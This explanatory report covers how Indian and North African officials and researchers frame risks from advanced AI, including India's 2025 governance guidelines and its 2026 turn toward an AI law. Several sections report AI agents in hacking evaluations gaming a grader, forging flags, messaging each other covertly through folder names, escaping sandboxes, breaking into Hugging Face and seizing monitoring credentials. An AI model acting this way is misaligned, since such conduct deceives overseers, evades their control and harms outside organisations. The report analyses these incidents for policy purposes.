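# How researchers in South Asia and North Africa frame risks from advanced AI

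## What counts as a risk from advanced AI, and who in these regions writes about it?

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. These include chatbots that answer questions about almost anything and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable systems, called frontier models. People in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Morocco, Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria are mainly users and customers of these models, so researchers and officials there usually have to work out what could go wrong without the access to unreleased models that some of their counterparts in San Francisco and London have.

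A threat model describes what could go wrong, how it would happen, who would get hurt and who could prevent it. Framing is a looser term for the choice of which risks to name, whom to hold responsible and which remedies to propose. Two people can agree on how a faked video of a candidate spreads before an election and still frame it differently, one as a crime by the person who made it, the other as negligence by the company that sold the tool.

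### Three classes of risk

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments launched at the first AI safety summit, in England in 2023, is the closest thing to an agreed list of risks. In the current edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, is the easiest risk to understand. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards.

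Malfunctions are harms nobody intended. They range from mild errors, such as inventing a fact or writing broken code, to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Systemic risks come from how widely people use AI, even when every system works as designed. Employers seem to want fewer early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing, although total employment had not moved when Bengio and colleagues looked. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, namely large-scale harm from the most powerful general-purpose models. The two meanings are easy to confuse.)

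The list has gaps that matter for these nine countries. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations scientific panel. Their chapter on systemic risks has one part on jobs and one on human autonomy, but none on dependence on foreign suppliers, who can withdraw or change a model. Of the nine countries' governments, only India's is on the published list of those that nominated experts to advise on the work. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also wrote a foreword that ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

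### What "Western alignment discourse" refers to

The phrase is shorthand for three connected activities, most of which happen in the United States and Britain.

Alignment research aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Dangerous-capability testing examines what a model could do if misused or acting on its own, such as breaking into a network or talking somebody through growing a pathogen. Companies, nonprofits and public AI safety institutes run these tests, and India has had such an institute since January 2025. In a safety framework, a company commits in advance to having a given safeguard ready if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of ability. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these commitments remain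 voluntary.

All of this happens close to the developers. A ministry in Dhaka or Rabat can read a company's framework but normally cannot run the test before the model reaches the country's citizens.

"Western" is a loose label, though, because Western researchers disagree among themselves about nearly everything above, including how much to focus on extinction. In *A new writing series*, a sharply critical commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, Okolo (2025) argued that safety discussions had "disproportionately focused on speculative existential risks" and had played down harms that people already suffer. Okolo wanted developers to test models against school and medical examinations from Africa, Brazil and Thailand instead of relying on the American bar exam, and wanted affected communities to help build the systems. Many scholars at American and European universities also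 think that discrimination, fraud and wrongful exclusion from public services should come first. The supposed orthodoxy is also broader than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Bengio and colleagues, for example, open their chapter on risks with scams, blackmail and fake intimate images.

Okolo's word "speculative" dates from February 2025. For at least one kind of risk it has aged badly.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

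In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger research model that the company did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness and asks it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking to find out what the models could do without them. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents.

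Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) Some of the tasks had no solution, by accident. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents on the server that supplied their software packages. They started leaving each other messages there by creating folders with the message as the name. About 1,200 agents joined in and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

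Within hours the agents worked out how to forge the flags. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had built no such check, and the forgeries would have passed. Some 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the world. The investigators think the agents did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

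OpenAI describes the break-in in its technical report. Agents used an unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet, found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens that users had exposed publicly, and uploaded a malicious dataset. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The timeline is at least as worrying as the hack. Agents had already used the package server as a message board in May, during training. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after it had crashed, and testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, when the company still did not know whose agents had attacked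 it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, on 20 July linked it to the attack, and told the public a day later. It concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Hugging Face reports that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This deserves more attention from countries that rent their AI from abroad, because a bank in Colombo or a ministry in Tunis could run into the same refusal during an emergency.

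The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the interpretation of motive. The counts come from a large dump of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI's account agrees with the broad story. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted.

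It is also unclear whether the episode counts as loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. They had judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities. The July agents acted outside anyone's control for several days, but there was a path to regaining control, and OpenAI started containment within about a day of noticing. The agents got as far as they did largely because the people with authority to stop them had not understood what the agents were doing.

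Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests. It later found a fourth case. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. Anthropic at first called the incidents something close to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it retracted that description and blamed the models' recklessness and their habit of explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment, which makes these cases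 milder than OpenAI's. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

By September, researchers in India were basing arguments on these events. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, reject both popular readings, that the machines "went rogue" and that they only did what training had rewarded. Ravindran is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The two ask why a company was running such a swarm in a container too weak to hold it, and they look for the answer in the money investors have put behind the promise of artificial general intelligence. For India, they want independent checks, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting. They largely accept the technical findings from METR and OpenAI, and add an argument about who is responsible.

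### Who has the models and the chips

American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI research institute. India is trying to join them. As of August 2026, its government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 8 of them for small language models, and granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million hours of subsidised chip time, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

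The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for training and running AI. India's public pool has more than 38,000 of them, according to Digital India, a government programme. Start-ups and universities can rent them for ₹65 an hour, less than one US dollar, according to PIB, the government's press office. The subsidy is real, but the scale is modest. The 9.3 million hours would keep the whole pool running for about ten days. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a measure based on an Nvidia chip. If every chip in the Indian pool were as fast as an H100, the pool would be roughly 0.2% of that total. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out private data centres in India, and both numbers are rising.

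According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries.

Owning chips does not end the dependence either. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists the hardware offered by suppliers to India's public pool, which comes from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, all American companies. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bangalore policy institute, argues that Indians wrongly assume the American dispute over chip sales to China does not concern them. The outcome will help decide whether India has one source of advanced computing power or several.

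Morocco's figures are in megawatts of data centre capacity and cover all computing, not only AI. Middle East AI News' *Nexus Core Systems signs Morocco AI factory MoU* puts Africa's total at about 400 megawatts and Morocco's share at roughly 35%, which would be about 140 megawatts. Nexus Core Systems plans to add 36 megawatts for AI, with 16 in Nouaceur, near Casablanca, and 20 in the north. It intends to build both sites in 2027, according to Developing Telecoms. ORF Middle East, an offshoot of an Indian think tank, estimates that data centres in the United States drew around 31,000 megawatts in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI chips now running in Morocco, so a direct comparison with India's 38,000 is not possible.

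Figures on users are even vaguer. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week in late 2025, and the number is surely higher now. In some countries, more than half the population used AI. The share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but that estimate is too broad to establish the share in India or Morocco. Since American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading systems, most people in the nine countries who use a leading system use a foreign one.

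### Where the evidence comes from

Government documents, research papers, institutes' programmes and publications, and signed commentary all show how people in these countries see the risks. Some carry more weight than others. A national strategy, for example, counts for more than a newspaper column by even an eminent writer, because it commits a government, at least on paper. Unsigned news reports are useful for facts such as chip counts but are poor evidence of what anyone thinks.

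The evidence is mostly in English. This matters little for India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, where officials and academics publish a great deal in English. It is a more serious limitation for Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, where they write in Arabic and French, for Egypt, where public debate is in Arabic, and for Bangladesh and Nepal, where much of the debate is in Bangla and Nepali. Finding few English sources from Algeria or Nepal is therefore weak evidence that people there have little to say about these risks.

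Writing about the "Global Majority" often fills gaps on South Asia and North Africa with material from neighboring regions. Okolo's Brookings series had commentaries on Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, but left South Asia and the Middle East for later. Her introduction mentions Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia only in a list of African countries with AI strategies. The African safety groups she describes, ILINA and AI Safety Cape Town, both work in sub-Saharan Africa.

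Researchers of South Asian or North African origin who work abroad need a separate label. Their views may well draw on where they grew up, but a professor at an American university has American colleagues, funders and readers, and usually has better access to AI companies than anyone in Lahore or Tunis. Treating such a person as a regional voice would hide the difference in position that makes the comparison worth drawing. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was born in Paris to parents from Morocco and has made his career in Montreal. Some outlets wrongly call him Moroccan-born, but his warnings about advanced AI are not evidence of a Moroccan view.

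## How does the Indian government describe the risks, and what changed in 2026?

Until the middle of 2026, the Indian government held that AI carried serious risks and that existing laws could deal with most of them. In October 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said the risks now required a separate law. Guidelines from November 2025 give the fullest account of the earlier position, and they already include some of what sounded new in October.

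### The guidelines of November 2025

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) on 5 November 2025. A committee that the ministry had appointed in July wrote them. They grew out of an earlier draft, which had drawn more than 2,500 comments from government bodies, companies, universities and individuals. The committee's chairman was Balaraman Ravindran, the Madras computer scientist who by September 2026 was arguing for independent checks and mandatory incident reporting. The guidelines are much milder than those proposals. They are non-binding advice to ministries, regulators and companies.

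The committee calls its seven principles sutras, after the short rules of Sanskrit texts. It took them from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, where another committee had written them for the financial sector in August 2025. They are: trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

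The principle of "Innovation over Restraint" is narrower than its name suggests. Its full wording is "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, it applies only when a bold policy and a cautious one look equally good in every other respect, which hardly ever happens. It matters more than that in practice, because the rest of the committee's advice also favours innovation. The committee wants regulators to pick the least burdensome tool that works, and to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they are necessary. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government press office's summary for the New Delhi summit in February, includes the full sentence in the body, but the key takeaways at the top leave out the condition and mention only innovation over restraint.

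"People First" pulls the other way. Under this principle, the committee writes, humans should "as far as possible, have final control over AI systems".

Part 2.4 of the guidelines, on risk mitigation, lists six risks. An annex matches examples of AI harm to Indian laws that already apply to them. Comparing the two lists suggests which risks the committee had a law in mind for.

| Risk in Part 2.4 | The committee's examples | Existing laws in the annex for harms of this kind |
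| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned data or models, attacks on AI in critical infrastructure | Information Technology Act, criminal code, child-protection law, securities law |
| Bias and discrimination | An employer decides about a job using inaccurate data | Laws on disability, transgender people, wages and crimes against lower castes and tribes |
| Transparency failures | A developer uses personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act |
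| Systemic risks | Disruption of the AI supply chain | None |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | None |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons | None, though another annex covers cybersecurity rules |

The committee calls the annex illustrative, so Indian law may cover risks that the annex omits. For example, the cybersecurity rules require organisations to report an incident to CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, within six hours and to keep their logs for 180 days. The reporting rule would apply to an Indian company that AI agents had broken into. But the committee relies on the annex to argue that India can manage without a new law, and nearly everything in it is a wrong that an identifiable person or company does to someone else. Neither annex names loss of control or systemic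 risk.

### Systemic risk and loss of control in the text

By systemic risk the committee means disruptions in the "AI value chain", which runs from data centres through models to finished applications. It lists market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation as causes. Such disruptions could cut India off from the AI it uses. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, leaves dependence on foreign suppliers out of its systemic risks. The difference makes sense for a country that rents most of its advanced AI from abroad, but Indian and British officials could misunderstand each other if they assume they mean the same thing by "systemic risk".

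Even within the document, the term's meaning shifts. In a foreword, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, complains that a few global players hold most of the world's computing power, data and models, which fits Part 2.4. A few lines later, Krishnan worries that "societal and systemic risks" could hold back the adoption of AI in India. Here the phrase seems to mean anything bad enough to discourage people from using AI.

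The committee's list of risks has one line on loss of control, about AI systems that "could disrupt public order and safety". Later in Part 2.4, the committee briefly explains that AI systems can evolve in ways that are difficult to predict. It says people should be able to review and override a system's output at critical decision points, before it does harm. Where the system works too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers (automatic stops) and other built-in limits. It says critical sectors should also have regular testing, monitoring, audit trails and reporting. Of the six recommendations at the end of Part 2.4, only the one on loss of control uses the word "require", while the others use softer verbs such as "encourage" and "guide".

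In a different chapter, under the heading of foresight, the committee warns about AI systems that communicate with each other without human involvement. It says such systems "may create covert protocols or collaborate with each other" in ways that worsen security problems and lead to "disruptive loss of control". This was a good forecast. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in folder names and breaking into Hugging Face.

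The committee's remedies would have done less well. It wanted clear monitoring standards, audit trails and a human at critical decision points. OpenAI had a monitoring tool and people on call, and the run continued anyway. Human oversight helps only if the person understands what the system is doing. The agents were also running in an American company's internal test, which no Indian regulator supervises.

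The evidence is mixed on how seriously the committee took the risk of losing control of AI. In its introduction, the committee cites a survey of AI researchers, some of whom expect AI to outperform humans at scientific research and creative work within a decade, and asks what that would mean for governance. Yet the ten-point summary at the front of the guidelines lists malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and national security, but not loss of control. The preface by Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, also omits it. PIB included loss of control again in the February summary. The committee names the risk and proposes safeguards, but it never describes how control would be lost, for instance through a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

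### Evidence of harm as the starting point

The committee recommends that India develop its own framework for assessing and classifying risks, based on "empirical evidence of harm", rather than import a foreign list. For example, Indian law restricts prenatal tests to stop parents from aborting girls. An AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee wants the government to review that law. An American or British framework would be unlikely to include this risk. The committee also singles out children, whom recommendation algorithms can keep hooked at the expense of their well-being, and women, who suffer most from fake intimate images.

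The evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents. Sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and a central system would draw on all of them. Companies could report their own failures confidentially and without fear of penalties. The government would base the risk framework on what these records show about which harms occur in India, how AI contributes to them and what usually causes them.

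This is a sensible way to learn about frequent harms, such as fraud or a welfare system that wrongly rejects claimants. It works badly for rare disasters, because the database will contain no examples until the first one happens. The committee recognised part of this problem and also recommended foresight research and simulation exercises. However, it advises regulators to prioritise "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". A loss of control over a power grid would count as such a threat, but a regulator with a small staff and many deepfake complaints will probably only deal with present harms.

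Voluntary reporting also has a weakness, since the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to take part. The committee responds that voluntary measures should come first, and that regulators may make some of them binding as the industry matures.

It took the same view of legislation. A separate AI law was not needed "at this stage", the committee wrote, "given the current assessment of risks". That wording allowed for a law later, and the action plan at the end of the guidelines includes new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" among its long-term items. But the committee surely did not expect the minister to pursue a law within a year.

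### The AI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced India's AI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, along with a pool of 18,000 subsidised chips and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute has a "hub and spoke" design. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities, research institutes and companies that take on projects. Its research is meant to use Indian data and suit India's languages and social conditions.

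A month earlier Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of parliament, had asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator and how the government would choose its members. The written reply, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covers chips, fellowships and start-up finance and lists 27 towns and cities that were to get data labs, but it answers neither question. On the institute itself, the junior minister Jitin Prasada wrote only that the government had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies about its design.

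The reply lists the first eight projects that the IndiaAI Mission selected under "Safe and Trusted AI", the heading under which the institute now works. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning, or making a trained model forget particular data. IIT Roorkee is generating artificial data to reduce bias, and a team in Raipur is looking for bias in health care systems. Other groups are working on privacy, on explaining the decisions of security systems, and on a tool for measuring a model's fairness. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source kit that lets the public help audit algorithms. Track-LLM, a project at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, comes closest to evaluating chatbots. It covers transparency and risk assessment for large language models.

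Most of these research topics deal with harms that Indians already suffer. Judging by their titles, none of them is about whether a model can hack a bank, help someone make a weapon or escape from a test environment. A second call for projects, in January 2025, added watermarking, deepfake detection, risk assessment and stress-testing tools, the last of which could in principle be used on a frontier model.

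The announcement named no director and gave no budget or number of staff. The institute does not seem to have published a test of any frontier model, perhaps partly because of its distributed design. That design is a cheap way to draw on good universities across the country, and it suits work on bias or Indian languages, where a small team can achieve a lot with public models. But a university department with a project grant can do little of what testing an unreleased model requires: negotiating access with the developer, keeping secrets, and employing specialists who are still there when the next model arrives six months later.

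By the autumn of 2026, some critics were writing as though the institute did not exist. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was published on 1 October, twenty months after the institute was announced. It warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world, and India "will inherit their answers".

The government says India has an AI Safety Institute. The committee described it in 2025 as "recently established" and gave it many jobs, including testing AI systems, drafting standards, advising regulators and representing India in the international network of such institutes. It also asked the government to give the institute adequate resources, which suggests that it did not yet have them. PIB's February summary is less definite about the institute's status. It lists the institute among the "new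 national institutions" whose establishment the guidelines recommend, alongside a governance group and an expert committee that did not exist when the guidelines came out. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an institute. India has a programme, called an institute, that funds research on trustworthy AI, but there is little public evidence of a standing team that can examine a frontier model.

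People who sell or use AI in India see the same gap. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X and is wary of a sweeping AI law. Mangalwedhe thinks India needs the capacity to test AI systems independently more urgently than another set of principles.

### The turn towards a law

As late as 19 December 2025, the government told the upper house that its AI framework could rely on existing laws and sector regulators, and that it saw no need, at that stage, for a single law across all sectors. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the statement named bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and limited transparency as harms. The list does not include loss of control or cyberattacks. Vaishnaw's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, published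 in February 2026, stressed inclusion and access. The government presented the guidelines to an international audience in New Delhi the same month.

The first clear sign of a change came on 3 July 2026, when Krishnan, the civil servant who had written the foreword to the guidelines, spoke to reporters at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. Krishnan said that new rules under old laws had been enough for the "initial concerns", such as deepfakes and effects on workers, but that now "we may need to make a new law", as Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. Krishnan and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and Krishnan now said "it appears that the time is getting right".

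The same conversation also covered three Chinese battery-management apps. The government had just asked Google and Apple to remove them from their stores, after videos spread of people using one of them to shut down electric rickshaws remotely. The apps have no obvious connection with AI, but the episode shows that the ministry was concerned that week about foreign software that could remotely shut things down on Indian streets.

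The Reserve Bank's 2025 report, as the drafting committee summarises it, was mostly about how banks should run their own AI. It called for board-approved AI policies, protection against attacks that corrupt a model, and a tiered system for reporting failures. It also recommended some tolerance for a first mistake. During 2026 the Reserve Bank came to treat frontier AI as a risk to financial stability, and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, warned about cyberattacks and fraud, which can affect even banks that don't use AI.

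On 23 September, while the technology press was widely covering the Hugging Face break-in, Business Standard reported that the government still saw no reason to slow India's AI efforts, because they focused on applications and on models designed around people's needs.

Two weeks later, in a speech on 8 October, Vaishnaw promised regulation and said that MeitY would publish a consultation paper within a month (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026). Its most important subject would be "safety related to AI use". He called deepfakes a nuisance that lures people into "believing wrong things", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The consultation paper would also cover skills and how to make sure that nobody gets left behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* also lists psychological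 risks. Vaishnaw expected the industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with these dangers.

Vaishnaw said that legislation alone would not be enough and that India needed a "techno-legal solution". The phrase, which is common in Indian policy, means building legal requirements into technology so that the system enforces them. The drafting committee gives the example of a data-sharing system first used in Indian finance, in which a digital token records a person's consent and data moves only with that permission. The committee thought that AI developers could train models on personal data in a similar way. It acknowledged that consent tokens do little to govern what a model does after training, and that people can get around the watermarks meant to identify deepfakes. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in a server is even harder to control this way, although the circuit breakers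 that the committee suggested for trading systems are at least the right kind of tool.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, at a conference that the broadcaster NDTV held in New Delhi. He said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and now required a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he wanted human oversight across all AI systems and their uses, and that he urged the three or four countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He did not explain what had changed since December.

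Newspapers offered their own explanation. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu report whose title means "A law to control AI?", opens with worldwide alarm about AI models that violate the limits people set for them and act in secret. Connecting that alarm to a law is natural after that summer, but the newspaper made the connection, not the minister.

### A new threat model, or only a new remedy?

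The incidents the newspapers cite cannot have started the change, because Krishnan raised the possibility of a law on 3 July and Hugging Face did not disclose the attack until 16 July. The incidents may well have made the government move faster, and they may explain why it went from a possible law in July to a promised one by October.

Arguably, only the remedy changed. Most of the dangers that officials named in 2026 were on the committee's 2025 list, and the list Vaishnaw gave on 8 October is, if anything, milder than Part 2.4. The government had been talking about deepfakes, psychological harm and skill shortages for years. On this reading, it had long thought that existing law would be enough until the risks grew, and it then decided that they had grown. The wording of the guidelines allows for this.

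But the emphasis also shifted towards cybersecurity. In December 2025 the government was telling parliament about bias and exclusion. By July 2026 its top technology official was speaking at a cybersecurity event about new threats for which the existing rules might not be enough. An Indian bank supervisor and an AI safety researcher in London can agree that hacking is a danger without sharing any view about superintelligence. Concern about hacking may be how frontier models came to worry India at all.

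The government's view of who can prevent the harm also shifted somewhat. The committee had spread responsibility across ministries, sector regulators, developers and the companies that deploy AI, in proportion to what each does. In October Vaishnaw placed responsibility first on the industry and called on the leading AI countries to set common principles for evaluation. The call for common principles suits India, which would like to be counted among the top three or four AI countries. It also fits the problem, since a frontier model's dangerous abilities are easiest to find and fix before release.

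The consultation paper should show whether the government's threat model has changed, but it has not appeared. The month that Vaishnaw allowed for it ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) gave the ministry's reason in its headline and described the delay in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption. Ministries often miss deadlines, and advanced AI is a convenient excuse. If the reason is sincere, it is the best evidence so far that the threat model has changed, because a more capable AI model would not be a reason to delay a paper about deepfakes and skills.

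In the 2025 guidelines, the committee wrote that India's general approach is to govern the applications of AI "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". That position will be worth checking against the paper when it comes out. Indian companies disagree about whether to keep it. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of the testing firm AiEnsured, told Business Standard that frontier AI needs a regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. Mangalwedhe would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model or a deployed system causes systemic harm in India, but would set binding rules for companies that use AI in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

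A law like the one Mangalwedhe suggests would do more for an Indian who loses a loan because of a faulty algorithm. It would not have applied to the July break-in, which happened during a developer's internal tests, before there was any application to govern. Padmanabhuni's regulator would at least have the right powers, but nobody in the Indian government has yet publicly explained how it would use them on a laboratory in California.

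## What do Indian researchers and institutes say?

Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that wrote India's mild guidelines of November 2025. Ten months later, after the agent incidents, he wanted compulsory measures. The article he published with Jayat Joshi on 20 September 2026 is mostly about what caused those incidents.

### Why the agents got out

Ravindran and Joshi divide OpenAI's security incidents into three phases. In the first, during training, copies of a model that OpenAI had trained to work together reached the internet within two weeks and had administrator access within six. The second phase was the evaluation, a set of almost 900 hacking tasks, about one in five of which no earlier model had solved. During the evaluation, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which then had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. In the third phase, some days later, agents got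 administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and the credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Ravindran and Joshi call two views of the incident limited. One is that the machines "went rogue", which treats the agents as the culprits. The other is that the agents "only did what they were rewarded for", which blames a badly designed score. The agents did chase the score, and they also attacked an outside company to learn how the grader worked, so that they could cheat it more convincingly. But neither view explains why the laboratory decided to run so many capable agents in a container too weak to hold them.

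Their explanation is economic. Investors fund frontier AI on the promise of artificial general intelligence, which the two compare to promising a star after showing that you can light a fire. In their analogy, a controlled fire is useful, but something with the power of a star could consume whatever is around it. A company that has made this promise has a strong reason to keep making its systems more powerful, and less reason to stop and check its safeguards. On this view, rogue behaviour comes from training runs that nobody outside the company checks.

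This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied what the agents did, not OpenAI's budget or deadlines. Ravindran and Joshi note that Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had similar incidents, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be commercial pressure, or it could be that everyone in the industry was new to containing agents this capable, and Anthropic's cases began with a configuration mistake.

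They are also wrong, or at least overstating, when they write that with the safeguards off there was no monitoring left to observe the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff let the run continue. This correction arguably helps their case, because a company that can overrule its own alarm needs outside oversight.

Ravindran and Joshi ask for independent checks of AI systems, tiered rules on access, and mandatory reporting of incidents. They think India's guidelines are thoughtful but lack a layer of experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

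In July, an independent inspector might have noticed that the package server gave agents a way out, but only an American authority could have sent one to OpenAI. Tiered access, which sets stricter conditions on who may use the most capable models, would not have stopped a company from testing its own model. But it could have helped the victim, Hugging Face, whose staff could not get commercial models to analyse the attack. A tier for verified defenders would address that problem. Mandatory reporting would have made a difference only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the June alarm as an incident, which they did not.

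Three months earlier, in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) discussed frontier risks for Carnegie India, the New Delhi branch of an American think tank. The attack became public about a month later. In that discussion, Ravindran said that AI companies were "not the big bad wolf in the picture" and that nobody should try to place blame. He praised companies for agreeing to measure how people use their models, and said the organisers had kept those commitments lightweight. By September he was blaming the way companies finance their training. He also wanted mandatory reporting, whereas his 2025 committee had proposed a confidential system without penalties.

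Ravindran does not seem to have changed his view on extinction. In June he named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety (the other was "explainability"). He said that opening a conversation in the Global South with a "0.0001 percent" existential risk was the wrong way to frame it, using the number as a figure of speech and not an estimate. He reasons that existential risk is a fine topic for countries that do not need AI for basic services, whereas in India AI could improve health care, schools and government offices for a great many people. His point is about where to start the conversation, so it holds even if a country that builds its basic services on AI has more to lose when the AI fails.

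Singh named emotional dependence on chatbots as the risk that gets too little attention. He described a study in which people who had been rude to someone online became less likely to apologise after discussing it with an AI model, because the model told them they had been right. He also counts job losses as a safety issue because he thinks AI is not ready to act independently and may not be in his lifetime. His guess about the timing looks weaker after a summer in which agents ran an intrusion for days without human direction, although being able to work unsupervised does not necessarily make an agent fit to do so.

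### A forecast from Madras

The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which Ravindran heads, had published a warning about agents in March. In *Governing AI Agents*, Mohanty (2026) predicted that by the end of 2027 hundreds of thousands of agents, if not millions, would be interacting with people and each other in ways their makers had not fully anticipated. Amlan Mohanty, the lead writer of India's guidelines, keeps their six categories of risk, including loss of control. He argues that agents make existing risks worse, and one of his interviewees expressed the reason as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps.

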